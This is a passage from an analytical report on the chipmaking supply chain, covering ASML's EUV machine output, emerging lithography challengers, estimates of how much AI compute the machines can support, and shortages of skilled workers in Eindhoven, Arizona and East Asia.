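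A high-NA machine costs about $400 million, roughly twice as much as a standard EUV machine. TSMC's chairman, C.C. Wei, told shareholders in June 2026 that the company owns some for research and that only their cost keeps them out of mass production. The Next Web's *ASML’s $400M chipmaking machine just shipped its first laptop processors* reports that TSMC does not expect to need high-NA for the two processes it plans to introduce in 2029.

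High-NA has widened ASML's technical lead more than its commercial lead. If another company could match ASML's standard EUV machine today, it could probably still sell to TSMC, the most important customer, for the rest of the decade.

High-NA EUV machines expose only half the usual area at once, so Intel and ASML want mask makers to adopt a larger mask, 6 by 12 inches instead of 6 by 6. ASML (2026) reports that the two companies are working on this with mask makers, design-software companies and other suppliers. If the larger mask becomes standard, a competitor will have to design its machine around a format that ASML helped to set.

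### The challengers outside China

Canon returned to advanced lithography with a different method, nanoimprint, and began selling a machine for it in 2023. The machine presses a patterned stamp into liquid resist, hardens the resist with ultraviolet light and lifts the stamp away. The process needs no EUV source or ZEISS mirrors. Canon says the machine can print lines 14 nm wide, fine enough for the 5 nm node.

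A nanoimprint stamp has to carry the pattern at its final size, whereas the pattern on an EUV mask can be four times larger. The stamp also touches the wafer, so a speck of dirt can damage it and leave the same defect in every field it prints afterwards. Liu (2026), in *Chinese start-up says its nanoimprint tech can produce optical chips without DUV*, notes that people still debate what volumes and yields nanoimprint can reach, and how useful it is for anything other than photonic chips, which process light. It may suit memory chips better than processors, because their patterns are more repetitive and they often have spare cells to replace faulty ones. Until a chipmaker reports good yields in volume production, Canon's machine is not a substitute for EUV in making AI processors.

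xLight, an American start-up, wants to replace only the light source in EUV machines. It is developing a free-electron laser, in which an accelerator drives electrons to nearly the speed of light and magnets shake them from side to side so that they emit an intense beam of light. One laser outside the fab would supply up to 20 EUV scanners.

In June 2026, the US government signed a final award of $150 million for xLight's prototype in Albany, according to NIST's *Department of Commerce Announces Finalization of CHIPS Incentives with xLight* (2026). xLight plans to start using the prototype in 2028 and aims to have it connected to an ASML scanner and running wafers by then, according to van Gerven's *Ousted Intel CEO Gelsinger joins alternative EUV source technology developer* (2025). As of October 2025, xLight had not yet exposed a wafer.

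Even if xLight's laser works, chipmakers will still need ASML's scanners and ZEISS's optics. Scanners supplied by xLight's laser would no longer need Cymer's source or TRUMPF's laser, which would remove two of the dependencies described in the previous section. But sharing a laser would create a new dependency, because if 20 scanners share one and it fails, all 20 stop unless the fab has a backup.

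Substrate, a start-up in San Francisco, is the most direct challenger. It has raised $100 million and built an X-ray lithography machine that uses a particle accelerator. It has published images of lines 12 nm wide and of holes 30 nm apart, and says its machine can match the resolution of high-NA EUV.

Patel and colleagues examined these claims in detail. They found the images promising, particularly the holes and the short gaps between the ends of lines, and judged the resolution to be in the high-NA class. However, the gaps between the lines are twice as wide as the lines, so the pitch is 36 nm. A standard EUV machine can print a tighter pitch in one exposure, and the most advanced processes will need a pitch of about 20 to 22 nm.

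Substrate's stated overlay of 1.6 nm is also worse than the roughly 0.9 nm that ASML achieves between different machines. But Substrate says the width of its lines varies by only 0.25 nm across a wafer, compared with 0.7 nm for ASML's latest standard machine. That would be exceptional if true, but most measuring equipment can't detect a variation that small.

X-rays can pass through the resist and damage the transistors underneath. They also release electrons that travel through the resist and blur the pattern, and the blur gets worse as the energy of the light rises. Substrate would have to show that it can control both effects while printing wafers quickly and with few defects, and it cannot show this with its published images alone.

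*US startup Substrate raises $100M to take on ASML and TSMC* (van Gerven, 2025) reports that Substrate wants to bring the price of an advanced wafer down from an estimated $100,000 to less than $10,000 by the end of the decade. Patel and colleagues modelled a 5 nm-class process using the assumptions most favourable to Substrate and found a saving of 25 percent. Their firm, SemiAnalysis, has worked with Substrate since 2022, although they say the analysts who did the technical assessment had no access to confidential information. Hutcheson (2025), in *The Chip Insider*, was more sceptical, pointing out that Substrate had attracted enormous press attention without a product for sale.

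Other companies are trying similar ideas. Inversion Semiconductor is also pursuing X-ray lithography with a particle accelerator (Li, 2026, *Inversion Semiconductor targets ASML with particle-accelerator X-ray lithography*).

Substrate hopes that customers will complete their first chip designs for its process in 2028, and Patel and colleagues expect volume production at the end of the decade at the earliest. Substrate intends to keep its machines for its own fabs. If it succeeds, chip designers will have another foundry to choose from, but TSMC, Samsung and Intel will still have to buy their EUV machines from ASML.

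## How many EUV machines can be built, and how much AI compute do they support?

ASML expects to ship about 65 standard EUV machines in 2026, over 50 percent more than in 2025, according to Earnings Whispers' *ASML Holding N.V. Q3 F2026 Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). In July ASML (2026) said it would add 30 percent to this capacity for 2027 and was investigating another 30 percent for 2028. That would allow about 85 machines in 2027 and, if the second increase goes ahead, 110 in 2028. These figures exclude high-NA machines. ASML sold one of those in the second quarter of 2026.

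ASML raised its production plans repeatedly during 2026. In April it expected to deliver at least 60 machines in 2026 and to have capacity for at least 80 in 2027, according to MarketBeat's *ASML Q1 2026 Pre Recorded Earnings Call Transcript* (2026). It gave higher figures in July, but by October these were also too low. Christophe Fouquet, ASML's chief executive, said the planned supply for both 2027 and 2028 would "not fully meet the demand of our customers", according to Xinhua's *ASML explores capacity expansion beyond 30 pct increase for 2028* (2026). The company is now considering perhaps a dozen machines on top of the 110, according to KSL's *Analysis-ASML's 'sold out' outlook forces investors to look beyond demand*.

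The figure for 2028 is less certain than the one for 2027. In July ASML had orders for nearly all of its 2027 output, but not for 110 machines in 2028. Roger Dassen, the chief financial officer, told investors on a call that month that ASML was preparing to build them anyway because customers' forecasts were so strong (transcript in Statementdog, *艾司摩爾 (ASML) 2026 Q2 法說會逐字稿*, 2026).

ASML also has to build more DUV machines. A 3 nm wafer goes through about 70 rounds of lithography, and only about 20 use EUV. ASML expects to ship about 130 immersion DUV machines in 2026 and is aiming for the same percentage increases as for EUV.

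### What limits the number of machines

**Floor space and assembly time.** Fouquet said in July that ASML could reach 110 machines a year in its existing clean rooms. Each machine occupies floor space while engineers assemble and test it, so the same floor can produce more machines if each one is finished sooner. With the same number of assembly places, going from 65 machines a year to 110 would require cutting each machine's time on the floor by about 40 percent. ASML may also fit in more assembly places, which would reduce the cut needed.

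To increase output much further, ASML needs new buildings. It began work on a second large campus in Eindhoven in September 2026, but the first phase will not open before 2029. Until then, its output depends on how fast it can work in its existing space and train people to build and install the machines.

**Optics.** A standard machine has ten mirrors between the light source and the wafer, so building 110 machines a year takes 1,100 mirrors, plus the collectors. Patel considers optics production among the hardest to expand because it is closer to a craft than to mass production. But Fouquet told investors in October that ASML's supply chain, including ZEISS, was not the limiting factor. He knows the suppliers' plans better than an outside analyst, but he had good reason to reassure shareholders. His statement applies to the increases ASML is planning now and does not show that ZEISS could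 supply mirrors for 200 machines a year.

The chip industry has been through many booms and busts, and a company that expands just before a bust ends up with idle factories. According to Patel, each company in the chain therefore prepares for somewhat less demand than its customers expect. These reductions add up, so ASML's suppliers plan for much less growth than AI companies do.

ASML's DUV business shows how a low forecast can limit later output. In 2025 the company had ZEISS prepare for far fewer immersion machines than customers wanted in 2026. As a result, ASML shipped few of them in the first half of 2026, though it expected to catch up in the second half and match its 2025 total. The delay was only a matter of months, but ZEISS was returning to a level of output it had already reached, which is easier than exceeding it.

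ASML is trying to make expansion less risky. It now asks for down payments that Dassen says are "enough to hurt" if a customer cancels. It is not yet accepting orders for 2029 and 2030, because it first wants to assess how many machines it can build and whether customers will be ready for them.

A chipmaker needs a finished clean room before it can use a new machine. Patel says a fab takes two to three years to build, while a data centre takes less than a year, and Amazon has finished some in eight months. Memory makers plan to open several very large fabs in phases over the coming years.

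TSMC said in July that it did not expect the supply of equipment to constrain its expansion, which is hard to reconcile with ASML's warning in October. TSMC may have ordered early enough to avoid the shortage, leaving other chipmakers short of machines. Memory makers are the most likely to be affected because their demand is growing fastest. ASML expected its sales of machines for memory to rise by more than 75 percent in 2026, compared with just over 25 percent for advanced logic.

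### More wafers from each machine

ASML can add capacity without building more machines, by making each one faster. In early 2026 it raised the rated throughput of its current model, the NXE:3800E, from 220 to 230 wafers an hour (ASML, 2026). The next model, the NXE:3800F, will be rated at 260, and ASML now expects to reach 330 in 2031. The 3800F will arrive in small numbers in 2027 and should add significantly to capacity from 2028.

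ASML is also phasing out its slower models. Dassen said that shipping 30 percent more machines in 2027 than in 2026 would increase the wafer capacity added that year by about 45 percent, so the average new machine would be about 11 percent faster. If all 110 machines in 2028 were 3800Fs, ASML would ship 69 percent more machines than in 2026 and add slightly more than twice as much wafer capacity.

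Fabs can also upgrade the machines they already have. According to ASML (2026), many of these upgrades are mainly software, so they take little machine time and raise output immediately. If every machine in an installed base of 300 became 5 percent faster, the added capacity would equal that of 15 new machines, without the extra floor space or months of installation. A fab can install each upgrade only once, so further gains depend on ASML developing new ones.

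In July ASML forecast that revenue from servicing and upgrading installed machines would grow by over 30 percent in 2026. By October it expected about 50 percent, largely because of strong demand for upgrades.

### From machines to gigawatts

In March 2026, Patel gave the best-known estimate of how much AI compute these machines can support. He measured compute in gigawatts (GW) of data-centre capacity, and started with the number of wafers needed to make enough of Nvidia's Rubin chips to fill 1 GW.

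| Type of wafer | Wafers per GW | EUV passes per wafer | EUV passes per GW |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 nm logic | 55,000 | 20 | 1.1 million |
| 5 nm logic | 6,000 | about 14 | 0.1 million |
| DRAM | 170,000 | about 5 | 0.8 million |
| Total | 231,000 | | 2.0 million |

Patel gives the wafer counts, the 20 passes for 3 nm and the total of 2 million. The 14 passes for 5 nm are the maximum van Gerven gave for TSMC's N5 process. Subtracting the 3 nm and 5 nm passes from the total leaves about five passes for each DRAM wafer, the same number SK Hynix uses in its latest DRAM. The figures are therefore consistent, and by this estimate memory takes about 40 percent of the EUV passes in an AI system.

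Patel then assumed that a machine processes 75 wafers an hour and runs 90 percent of the time:

75 wafers × 8,760 hours × 0.9 ≈ 590,000 passes a year

2,000,000 passes / 590,000 ≈ 3.4 machines per GW

Patel rounds this to three and a half machines. The machines keep producing for many years, and each year they can make the chips for another gigawatt.

Patel started from an installed base of 250 to 300 machines. This is consistent with ZEISS having delivered just over 300 sets of mirrors, since some went into early models or machines that ASML had yet to finish. He added 70 machines for 2026 and 80 for 2027, rising to 100 in 2030, which gives about 700 by the end of the decade. If all of them made AI chips, they could support 200 GW of new compute a year.

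Patel expected ASML to make a little over 100 machines a year by the end of the decade, even if its suppliers expanded very aggressively, but ASML now plans to pass that number in 2028. The extra machines come late, so they have a limited effect on the total by 2030. If ASML built 65, 85 and 110 machines in 2026, 2027 and 2028 and then stayed at 110 a year, the installed base at the end of 2030 would be 730 to 780, assuming fabs retired none.

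A machine that arrives late in 2030 will also produce little that year. By Patel's figures, only about 600 machines would be in place at the start of 2030. The 200 GW is therefore the production rate the industry could reach once all 700 machines were running, and output in 2030 would be about a seventh lower.

The price of the machines does little to limit demand. Patel puts the price of three and a half machines at $1.2 billion, compared with about $50 billion for the gigawatt of data-centre capacity they make possible. ASML could charge much more without making AI compute noticeably more expensive. It has agreed higher prices with its main customers, and these will take full effect from 2028.

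### How the answer changes with the assumptions

ASML rates the 3800E at 230 wafers an hour, three times the figure Patel used. At that speed, 1.1 machines could support a gigawatt of AI compute a year, and 700 machines could support more than 600 GW.

Real throughput is lower, probably in large part because fabs use a higher dose of light than the standard test to reduce random defects. If exposure takes 60 percent of the machine's time, as Fomenkov and colleagues assumed, doubling the dose makes each wafer take 1.6 times as long. A machine rated at 230 wafers an hour would then print 144, and a 2017 machine rated at 125 would print 78. Fabs presumably lose more time to mask changes, test wafers and waiting for other equipment.

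Patel's figure of 75 is therefore reasonable for the oldest machines but looks low for 2030, because well over half of the machines installed by then will be ones ASML delivered in 2026 or later. He says he ignored improvements in throughput for simplicity. An average of 110 seems plausible, although finer patterns may need higher doses, which would offset some of the gain.

Uptime matters less. If machines ran 80 percent of the time instead of 90, a gigawatt would take 3.8 machines instead of 3.4.

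The first version of TSMC's 3 nm process had about 25 EUV layers, not 20, and ASML expects DRAM to need seven to ten EUV passes per wafer by 2030. At 25 passes for each 3 nm wafer and ten for each DRAM wafer, a gigawatt of AI compute would take about 3.2 million passes, or 5.4 machines at 75 wafers an hour.

Patel's figure of 55,000 wafers per gigawatt is harder to check because he did not break it down. A wafer holds roughly 60 chips of the largest size that an EUV machine can print in one exposure. If all 55,000 wafers went to Rubin's processors and every chip worked, they would make 1.65 million accelerators with two processor chips each. A gigawatt would give each accelerator about 600 W, which is less than the 700 W that Nvidia's H100, an older accelerator with one processor chip, can draw on its own.

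So either the estimate is too high, or a large share of the wafers goes to other chips or faulty ones. Patel says Nvidia is also moving its central processors, switches and network chips to 3 nm, which would explain some of the difference. If Rubin needed only half as many 3 nm wafers, a gigawatt would take 1.45 million passes, or about 2.5 machines.

Computing capacity can also grow faster than the number of gigawatts, because each new generation of chips does more calculations with the same power.

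**AI's share of machine time.** Chips for phones, personal computers and ordinary servers also need EUV. Enverus, an energy consultancy, estimates that AI used 20 to 25 percent of all EUV passes in 2025 and will use about 30 percent by 2030 (summarised in Haubert, 2026, *The Binding Constraint*). Enverus expects AI chipmakers to grow mainly by using new machines, because other customers have reserved most of the existing capacity.

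The share could rise further than that. Nvidia is now TSMC's largest customer, and SemiAnalysis expects it to take around 70 percent of TSMC's 3 nm capacity by 2027. Apple used most of that capacity until recently but is moving to 2 nm. However, Patel says TSMC would rather give capacity to makers of central processors, from whom it expects steadier growth, than to makers of AI chips.

The table shows the effect of changing these assumptions. Every row uses 700 machines and 90 percent uptime.

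| Case | Wafers an hour | EUV passes per GW | AI's share | GW a year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patel's assumptions, all machines on AI | 75 | 2.0 million | 100% | 207 |
| AI's share as Enverus expects | 75 | 2.0 million | 30% | 62 |
| Larger AI share | 75 | 2.0 million | 50% | 103 |
| Faster machines | 110 | 2.0 million | 30% | 91 |
| Half as many 3 nm wafers | 75 | 1.45 million | 30% | 86 |
| More passes per wafer | 75 | 3.2 million | 30% | 39 |
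| Faster machines and more passes | 110 | 3.2 million | 30% | 57 |
| ASML's rated speed | 230 | 2.0 million | 30% | 190 |

If AI gets 30 percent of machine time, the reasonable cases give about 40 to 90 GW a year. The machines cannot reach their rated speed in practice. Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wants 52 GW a year by 2030. Patel points out that this is only a quarter of his 200 GW figure, so the machines could support it. But at a 30 percent share, OpenAI would need more than four fifths of the 62 GW available to all AI companies. It could reach its goal only if AI took capacity from other products or OpenAI took most of the AI capacity from its rivals.

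### Why Enverus expects so much less

Enverus forecasts that the industry will produce 25 GW of AI chips in 2030, with a range of 18 to 35 GW. That is an eighth of Patel's 200 GW, which is an estimate of what the machines could produce if they made only AI chips, rather than a forecast of actual production.

AI's share of machine time explains most of the gap. If AI gets 30 percent of machine time, Patel's method gives about 62 GW, two and a half times the Enverus forecast of 25 GW. For 30 percent of 700 machines to produce only 25 GW, each gigawatt would have to take 8.4 machines, which is more than it takes in the case with extra passes per wafer.

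Enverus may expect fewer machines, lower throughput or more wafers per gigawatt. It may also count only the electricity that the chips draw, leaving out cooling and other equipment, in which case its 25 GW would require more data-centre capacity. Haubert names advanced packaging as the main near-term bottleneck, so Enverus may also expect some chips made with EUV to wait for packaging.

The two forecasts also seem to differ about the present. Enverus estimates that the industry produced about 1.2 GW of AI chips in 2023. Reaching 25 GW in 2030 would require growth of about 54 percent a year, which, at a steady rate, would put production between 4 and 5 GW in 2026. Patel expects the United States alone to add roughly 20 GW of data-centre capacity that year. Some of that will be for other kinds of computing, but he also expects OpenAI and Anthropic to add about 6 GW between them by the end of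 2026. If he is roughly right, Enverus's forecast for 2030 is too low. However, his figures all come from the same firm, so they are not independent.

### Which input is scarcest

EUV machines limit AI compute only if chipmakers have enough of everything else. Epoch AI describes advanced logic wafers, HBM and CoWoS packaging as the three main bottlenecks, and says all three have been in tight supply since 2023. Its *AI Chip Components* estimates how much of each the largest AI chip designers (Nvidia, AMD, Google and Amazon) used in 2024 and 2025.

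Epoch AI, a research group, starts from estimates of how many chips each designer produced, works out the components they needed, allowing for yield, and compares the result with its estimate of world supply. The four designers used most of the world's CoWoS and HBM, but a smaller share of advanced logic wafers, many of which went to phone and computer chips. Chipmakers could therefore shift logic wafers from phones to AI, but they had far less HBM and packaging to shift. Patel makes a similar point about packaging, which the industry had to expand almost from nothing.

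The data do not show that the four designers used the whole supply of any component. For 2025 as a whole, Epoch AI finds almost no chance that their demand for CoWoS exceeded supply, and about a 5 percent chance for HBM. The rest of the supply may have gone to other companies, been stockpiled or gone unused, or the apparent surplus may reflect errors in the estimates. In the last quarter of 2024, about 38 percent of HBM did not go to the four designers, which fits reports that Chinese companies were stockpiling it before American export controls took effect.

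Epoch AI's list does not include EUV, but HBM and logic wafers depend on it. CoWoS packaging does not, so more EUV machines will not increase the output of AI chips if packaging is the limit. They will increase it if HBM or logic wafers are the limit, once there are fabs to put the machines in.

The main limit on AI compute has changed several times. According to the interview with Patel, it was packaging a few years ago and power for data centres in 2025. By early 2026, logic wafers and memory had become harder to get. When Google asked TSMC for more wafers, TSMC could offer only 5 to 10 percent more for 2026. Enverus, writing in June, still considered packaging the main near-term constraint. Both accounts may be right, because a company that has secured packaging can still be short of memory.

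Patel expects EUV machines to become the limit in 2028 or 2029, because data centres, packaging plants and even fabs can expand faster than ASML's supply chain. ASML's warning in October supports this. A machine takes months to install and a wafer takes months to finish, so a shortage of machines in 2027 will mostly reduce the supply of chips in 2028. Fouquet said customers expected their own supply to fall short of demand until at least 2028.

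This depends on demand staying as high as customers predict. Janardan Menon, an analyst at Jefferies, told Reuters that worries about financing AI projects and constraints such as the supply of electricity could hurt ASML. If these problems slow data-centre construction, chipmakers will not need all the machines they have asked for. ASML also benefits when customers believe its machines are scarce, because they then order earlier and accept higher prices. Still, the large down payments suggest much of the demand is real.

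### Making AI chips without EUV

If chipmakers ran short of EUV machines, they could try to make more AI chips at 7 nm using only DUV. Patel's interviewer, Dwarkesh Patel, suggested that this might add 50 or 100 GW of AI compute. Nvidia's A100, a 7 nm chip, performs about 312 trillion operations a second, while a B100, made on a newer process, performs a little over 1,000 trillion in the same number format. Some of that threefold gain came from better design, which Nvidia could also use in a new 7 nm chip.

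Dylan Patel replied that the real difference is much larger, because AI models run across many chips. Data move at tens of terabytes a second within a chip, about one terabyte a second between neighbouring chips, and a tenth of that between racks. A 7 nm chip fits less computing power into the same area, so a model has to run on more chips and spends more time moving data between them. Nvidia's Blackwell chips perform about 20 times as well as its older Hopper chips when running models such as DeepSeek's at 100 tokens (pieces of text) a second.

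That comparison also gives some support to the other side, because Hopper and Blackwell come from the same generation of manufacturing process, so the gain came from design, networking and software rather than finer printing. Patel accepts that Nvidia could carry some of these improvements back to 7 nm, and that chipmakers might do this if they were desperate for compute and accepted the higher cost and power use. However, the new chips would still need memory, which would take up EUV capacity if it were the latest HBM.

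## Where does a shortage of skilled people hold production back?

ASML wants to raise its output from 65 standard EUV machines in 2026 to 110 in 2028, mostly in buildings it already has. It needs more people to build, install and service those machines, and chipmakers need people to construct and run fabs. A company with enough money can hire some of these workers within months, but not those whose skills come from years of work on EUV machines or in an advanced fab, because few companies can teach those skills.

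### Who does the work, and how long they take to train

**Designers and builders** work at ASML, its subsidiary Cymer, ZEISS and their suppliers. ASML employs over 24,000 people in the Netherlands, according to DutchReview's *ASML to fire 1,700 people, despite record year*, and roughly 43,000 worldwide. Patel guesses that fewer than 1,000 people at ZEISS work on EUV optics. ZEISS's whole chip-equipment division employs several thousand, so his guess is plausible only if it counts just the specialists who make and test the mirrors. In the Netherlands, a master's degree in engineering usually takes five years, and a doctorate takes about four more. A precision optician's apprenticeship in Germany takes three and a half years.

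**Field engineers** install the machines in customers' fabs and keep them running. ASML told reporters in January 2026 that it has training centres around the world, and that about 400 employees a day train at the one in Veldhoven on the same models that customers use. The need for field engineers will grow faster than ASML's output. If installation takes six months, 110 deliveries a year means about 55 installations under way at any time, compared with about 33 at the 2026 rate. The installed base, all of which needs servicing, may grow to two and a half times its present size by the end of 2030.

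**Process engineers** work for the chipmakers and raise yield. TSMC advertises for engineers who can trace faults from electrical measurements of the wafers and work with the yield and equipment teams. These engineers need a degree and then experience with a particular process. TSMC sent many of its first American recruits to Taiwan for 12 to 18 months.

**Technicians and construction workers** operate equipment, assemble modules and build fabs. Some need little training before they start. Benchmark, a manufacturer with a factory in the Netherlands, trains new recruits for a week and a half and then pairs each with an experienced colleague on the factory floor, according to Brouwers (2026), in *Beethoven summit covers education pipeline and factory floor*. American electricians and pipefitters serve apprenticeships of four or five years, but a fab builder can hire people who already qualified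 in other industries.

The last column of this table is a rough estimate, except for process engineers, where it reflects TSMC's training programme.

| Workforce | Education or apprenticeship | Further time to work independently |
|---|---|---|
| Designers and builders | 3.5 to 9 years | several years |
| Field engineers | 2 to 5 years | 1 to 2 years |
| Process engineers | 4 to 9 years | 1 to 1.5 years |
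| Technicians | days to 2 years | weeks to months |
| Construction trades | 4 to 5 years | weeks |

### Why written instructions are not enough

Much of what these workers know is tacit knowledge, which is learned by doing and hard to convey in writing. For example, an engineer may recognise from a pattern of small errors that a part is about to fail, but be unable to write a rule that a beginner could follow.

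In the early 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied several laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of carbon dioxide laser. None succeeded using published papers alone. Every laboratory that built a working laser had been in contact with people who already had one.

In chipmaking, too, knowledge spreads between companies far more slowly than it builds up inside them. Irwin and Klenow (1994) found that a memory-chip maker's production costs fell by about 20 percent each time its total past output doubled. A firm learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one. Intel responded to the difficulty of transferring knowledge with a policy called "Copy Exactly", under which a new fab reproduces an existing one down to small details, because nobody can be sure which details affect yield.

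Tacit knowledge also limits how fast a company can expand, because experienced workers have to teach new ones. Suppose a company with 1,000 optics specialists hires 200 trainees, and each trainee takes up a quarter of a specialist's time. The company loses the work of 50 specialists until the trainees become productive. If that takes three years and the company starts hiring only when orders arrive, it will produce slightly less while customers want more.

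Roland van Vliet, a co-founder of the Dutch measuring-equipment company Nearfield Instruments, said in October 2026 that finding foreign talent is often easier than making new recruits productive. ASML seems to have a similar concern, since its annual report for 2025 lists reducing "time-to-competence" among its aims for staff training.

A company that moves production has to move experienced people too, or wait for new ones to learn. Chinese companies have tried to recruit ASML veterans for the same reason. ASML would probably recover faster from a fire that destroyed an assembly hall than from the loss of the hall's staff.

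### Eindhoven's limits on growth

ASML and many of its suppliers are in Brainport, the region around Eindhoven, where they compete for the same workers, homes and electricity. In 2024, ASML threatened to build new factories abroad unless officials provided building permits, better roads and electrical connections, according to Sterling's *ASML breaks ground on new manufacturing facilities in major expansion*.

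The Dutch government responded in March 2024 with Project Beethoven, a €2.51 billion package. *The Netherlands to invest euro 2.5 billion to strengthen business climate* (Government of the Netherlands, 2024) lists €450 million for education up to the end of 2030, just over €1 billion for transport, and €425 million to help build nearly 20,000 homes on top of the 45,000 already planned. SEMI (2025), the chip industry's trade association, puts Brainport's share of the education money at €275 million.

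Beethoven aims to train 33,000 additional people for the industry by 2030 (Vels, *The race for chips is also a race for talent*, 2026). Eindhoven's technical university had promised 263 more master's students in 2026 than in 2023–24, and attracted 470 (Cursor, *TU/e exceeds Beethoven master's program growth target*, 2026). But a student who started a two-year master's in 2026 won't graduate until 2028, when ASML hopes to be building 110 machines a year. Some will drop out, and some will work in other industries or leave the country.

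The region also depends on foreign workers. About 40 percent of ASML's Dutch workforce was foreign, according to press reports in 2024, and Nearfield employs people of 52 nationalities. But Dutch politicians have moved to reduce a tax break for skilled migrants and proposed limits on degree courses taught in English. Van Vliet warned that foreign staff may not feel at home in a country where migration has become so divisive.

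Housing may limit the supply of skilled workers more immediately than visas. About 55,000 planned homes in the province of Brabant can't get an electricity connection for now, and almost half are in Brainport, according to Omroep Brabant's *Grootste partij trekt aan de bel over groei ASML* (2026). The Brainport share could exceed the 20,000 homes that Beethoven was meant to add. Without a quick solution, three quarters of the region's planned construction could stall for years.

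Since July 2026, grid companies are no longer allowed to reserve capacity for small users such as new homes. ASML has priority over those homes, so its new factory can get power while its future employees struggle to find housing. PRO, the largest party on Eindhoven's council, supported the factory in March but asked in October whether the city could cope with 20,000 ASML workers if housing fell behind.

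To try to get round the problem, the province has started five trials of housing designed for places with little spare grid capacity, including one in Eindhoven and one in nearby Helmond, according to Provincie Noord-Brabant's *Brabant breidt crisisaanpak netcongestie uit en start pilots voor netbewuste woningbouw* (2026). The grid often has room outside peak hours, so homes that shift their electricity use to those times might be able to connect sooner.

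The new campus could eventually hold up to 20,000 workers, but ASML (2026) expects the first phase to house at least 3,000 people in 2029, mostly staff who move from its existing sites. The schedule has already slipped, because in March ASML still hoped to have 5,000 employees there by early 2028, according to Roos (2026) in *ASML’s BIC expansion gets the final green light*. The housing shortage therefore matters mainly for ASML's growth after 2028, although it already makes recruitment harder for every company in the region.

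### Job cuts during a shortage

In January 2026, shortly before it began raising its production plans, ASML announced that it would cut about 1,700 jobs. NL Times reported that 1,400 of them were in the Netherlands and 300 in the United States. The cuts amounted to about 4 percent of ASML's staff, according to The Edge Singapore.

The cuts mainly affected managers in the technology and IT departments. ASML (2026) said its engineers had complained that slow procedures kept them from engineering. It planned to assign most engineers to a specific product and create new engineering jobs, while continuing to hire in manufacturing and customer support. Unions pointed out that the cuts contradicted the expansion plans. One union, De Unie, warned that many expatriates might have to leave the country if they lost their jobs.

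ASML later reduced its planned job cuts. In May it agreed a plan with the unions to limit forced departures, and in June it expected the final number to be "a lot less" than 1,000. Redundancies will take effect from May 2027, according to *ASML to cut fewer jobs after talks with Dutch unions* (Peverieri and Van Campenhout, 2026).

The shortage may still be real despite the cuts, since a surplus manager can't necessarily align a mirror or repair a laser. But the cuts show that a company can be short of engineering time partly because of how it organises its engineers. If simpler procedures gave 10,000 engineers two more hours of engineering in a 40-hour week, ASML would gain as much engineering time as it would by hiring 500 more engineers, without having to train or house anyone.

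### TSMC's first fab in Arizona

In July 2023, TSMC postponed production at its first Arizona fab from 2024 to 2025. Its chairman, Mark Liu, blamed "an insufficient amount of skilled workers" with the expertise to install equipment in a chip factory, and said TSMC would send experienced technicians from Taiwan to train local staff. Quartz cites a report that more than 500 workers would go.

Arizona's construction unions disputed this, saying that TSMC was using the supposed shortage as an excuse to bring in cheaper foreign labour and that poor management had caused the delays. The local pipefitters' union petitioned politicians to refuse the visas. In December 2023, TSMC and the unions reached an agreement that covered training, safety and the use of foreign specialists.

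Both sides were partly right. Arizona had plenty of qualified pipefitters and electricians, but few had installed equipment in a fab as advanced as this one. TSMC had little experience of building in the United States or working with American unions.

Relations inside the fab were also difficult. American engineers told the news site Rest of World in 2024 that they had struggled with long hours, rigid hierarchies and documents in Mandarin. The language barrier matters because newcomers pick up tacit knowledge largely by talking to experienced colleagues.

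A group of current and former employees sued TSMC that August. By November the suit was a class action with 13 plaintiffs, who accused the company of discriminating against people who were not East Asian or not of Taiwanese or Chinese origin (Taipei Times (2024)). The suit has since grown to more than 30 plaintiffs, who also allege harassment and unsafe working conditions, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chipmaking giant TSMC hit with class-action lawsuit in the U.S*. TSMC has declined to discuss the allegations outside court but says it wants its Arizona workplace to be safe and inclusive.

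The fab nevertheless began volume production in the last quarter of 2024, earlier than TSMC had expected when it announced the delay. In October 2024, Rick Cassidy, who led TSMC's American business, said the yield in early production was about 4 percentage points higher than at comparable fabs in Taiwan.

This is strong evidence that a new workforce can reach high yields in a new country. However, about half of the site's 2,200 employees in August 2024 had come from Taiwan, where TSMC had already used the same process for years. Arizona shows that TSMC can transfer a mature process by sending many of its own people, but not that another company could do so without them, or that TSMC could if Taiwan's engineers couldn't travel.

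### Fewer young people in Taiwan and South Korea

The countries that supply most of these experienced engineers will have fewer young people to train. Taiwan recorded about 271,000 births in 1998 and 199,000 in 2008, so roughly a quarter fewer people turned 18 in 2026 than in 2016. South Korea's births fell by a similar proportion over the same period, from about 640,000 to 466,000.

In 2024 Taiwan had about 135,000 births and South Korea about 238,000. Without migration, the number of 18-year-olds will therefore fall by another third in Taiwan and another half in South Korea by 2042.

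Chipmakers can offset some of this by attracting a larger share of each year's students. TSMC, which pays well by Taiwanese standards, will probably still get most of the engineers it wants, leaving smaller suppliers with fewer. In South Korea, chipmakers also compete with medicine for the strongest students. Until 2030, students' choice of subject will probably matter more than the number of births, because nearly everyone who could become a chip engineer by then is already in their late teens or older.

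### What shortage forecasts measure

The best-known forecast comes from the Semiconductor Industry Association, an American trade group, and the consultancy Oxford Economics. In 2023 they expected the American chip workforce to grow from about 345,000 to 460,000 by 2030, and estimated that 67,000 of the 115,000 new jobs might go unfilled. Those 67,000 jobs include about 26,000 for technicians, 27,000 for engineers and 13,000 for computer scientists.

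The estimate compares the number of jobs that planned investment would create with the number of suitable graduates at current rates. The result depends on companies building what they have announced, and on students and workers not responding to the new jobs, so it is better read as a warning about what would happen if nothing changed than as a prediction.

The forecast required about 16,000 additional jobs a year, but hiring has been less steady. Intel announced about 15,000 job cuts worldwide in August 2024, and later postponed its first Ohio fab to 2030 or 2031. TSMC was still hiring in Arizona, where it had more than 3,000 employees by July 2025, according to FTV News' *TSMC faces discrimination class action lawsuit in US*. Intel's cuts released experienced people into the American labour market, but some, such as process engineers in Oregon, may not want to move to Phoenix.

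South Korea's chip industry association used a similar approach in 2022, when it expected the industry to need 304,000 workers in 2031, up from 177,000 in 2021, and to be 54,000 short. The Dutch government also based Beethoven on companies' growth forecasts and investment plans, and said it would adjust its commitments if those plans changed. All three forecasts come from employers or rely on what employers say they will need, and employers benefit when governments pay for training.

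### Would higher pay solve the problem?

Some economists argue that employers who complain of a shortage are often just unwilling to pay enough. ASML could afford to pay more. An extra €20,000 for each of its 43,000 employees would have cost less than a tenth of its €9.6 billion profit in 2025. Rising pay would be better evidence of a shortage than employers' complaints.

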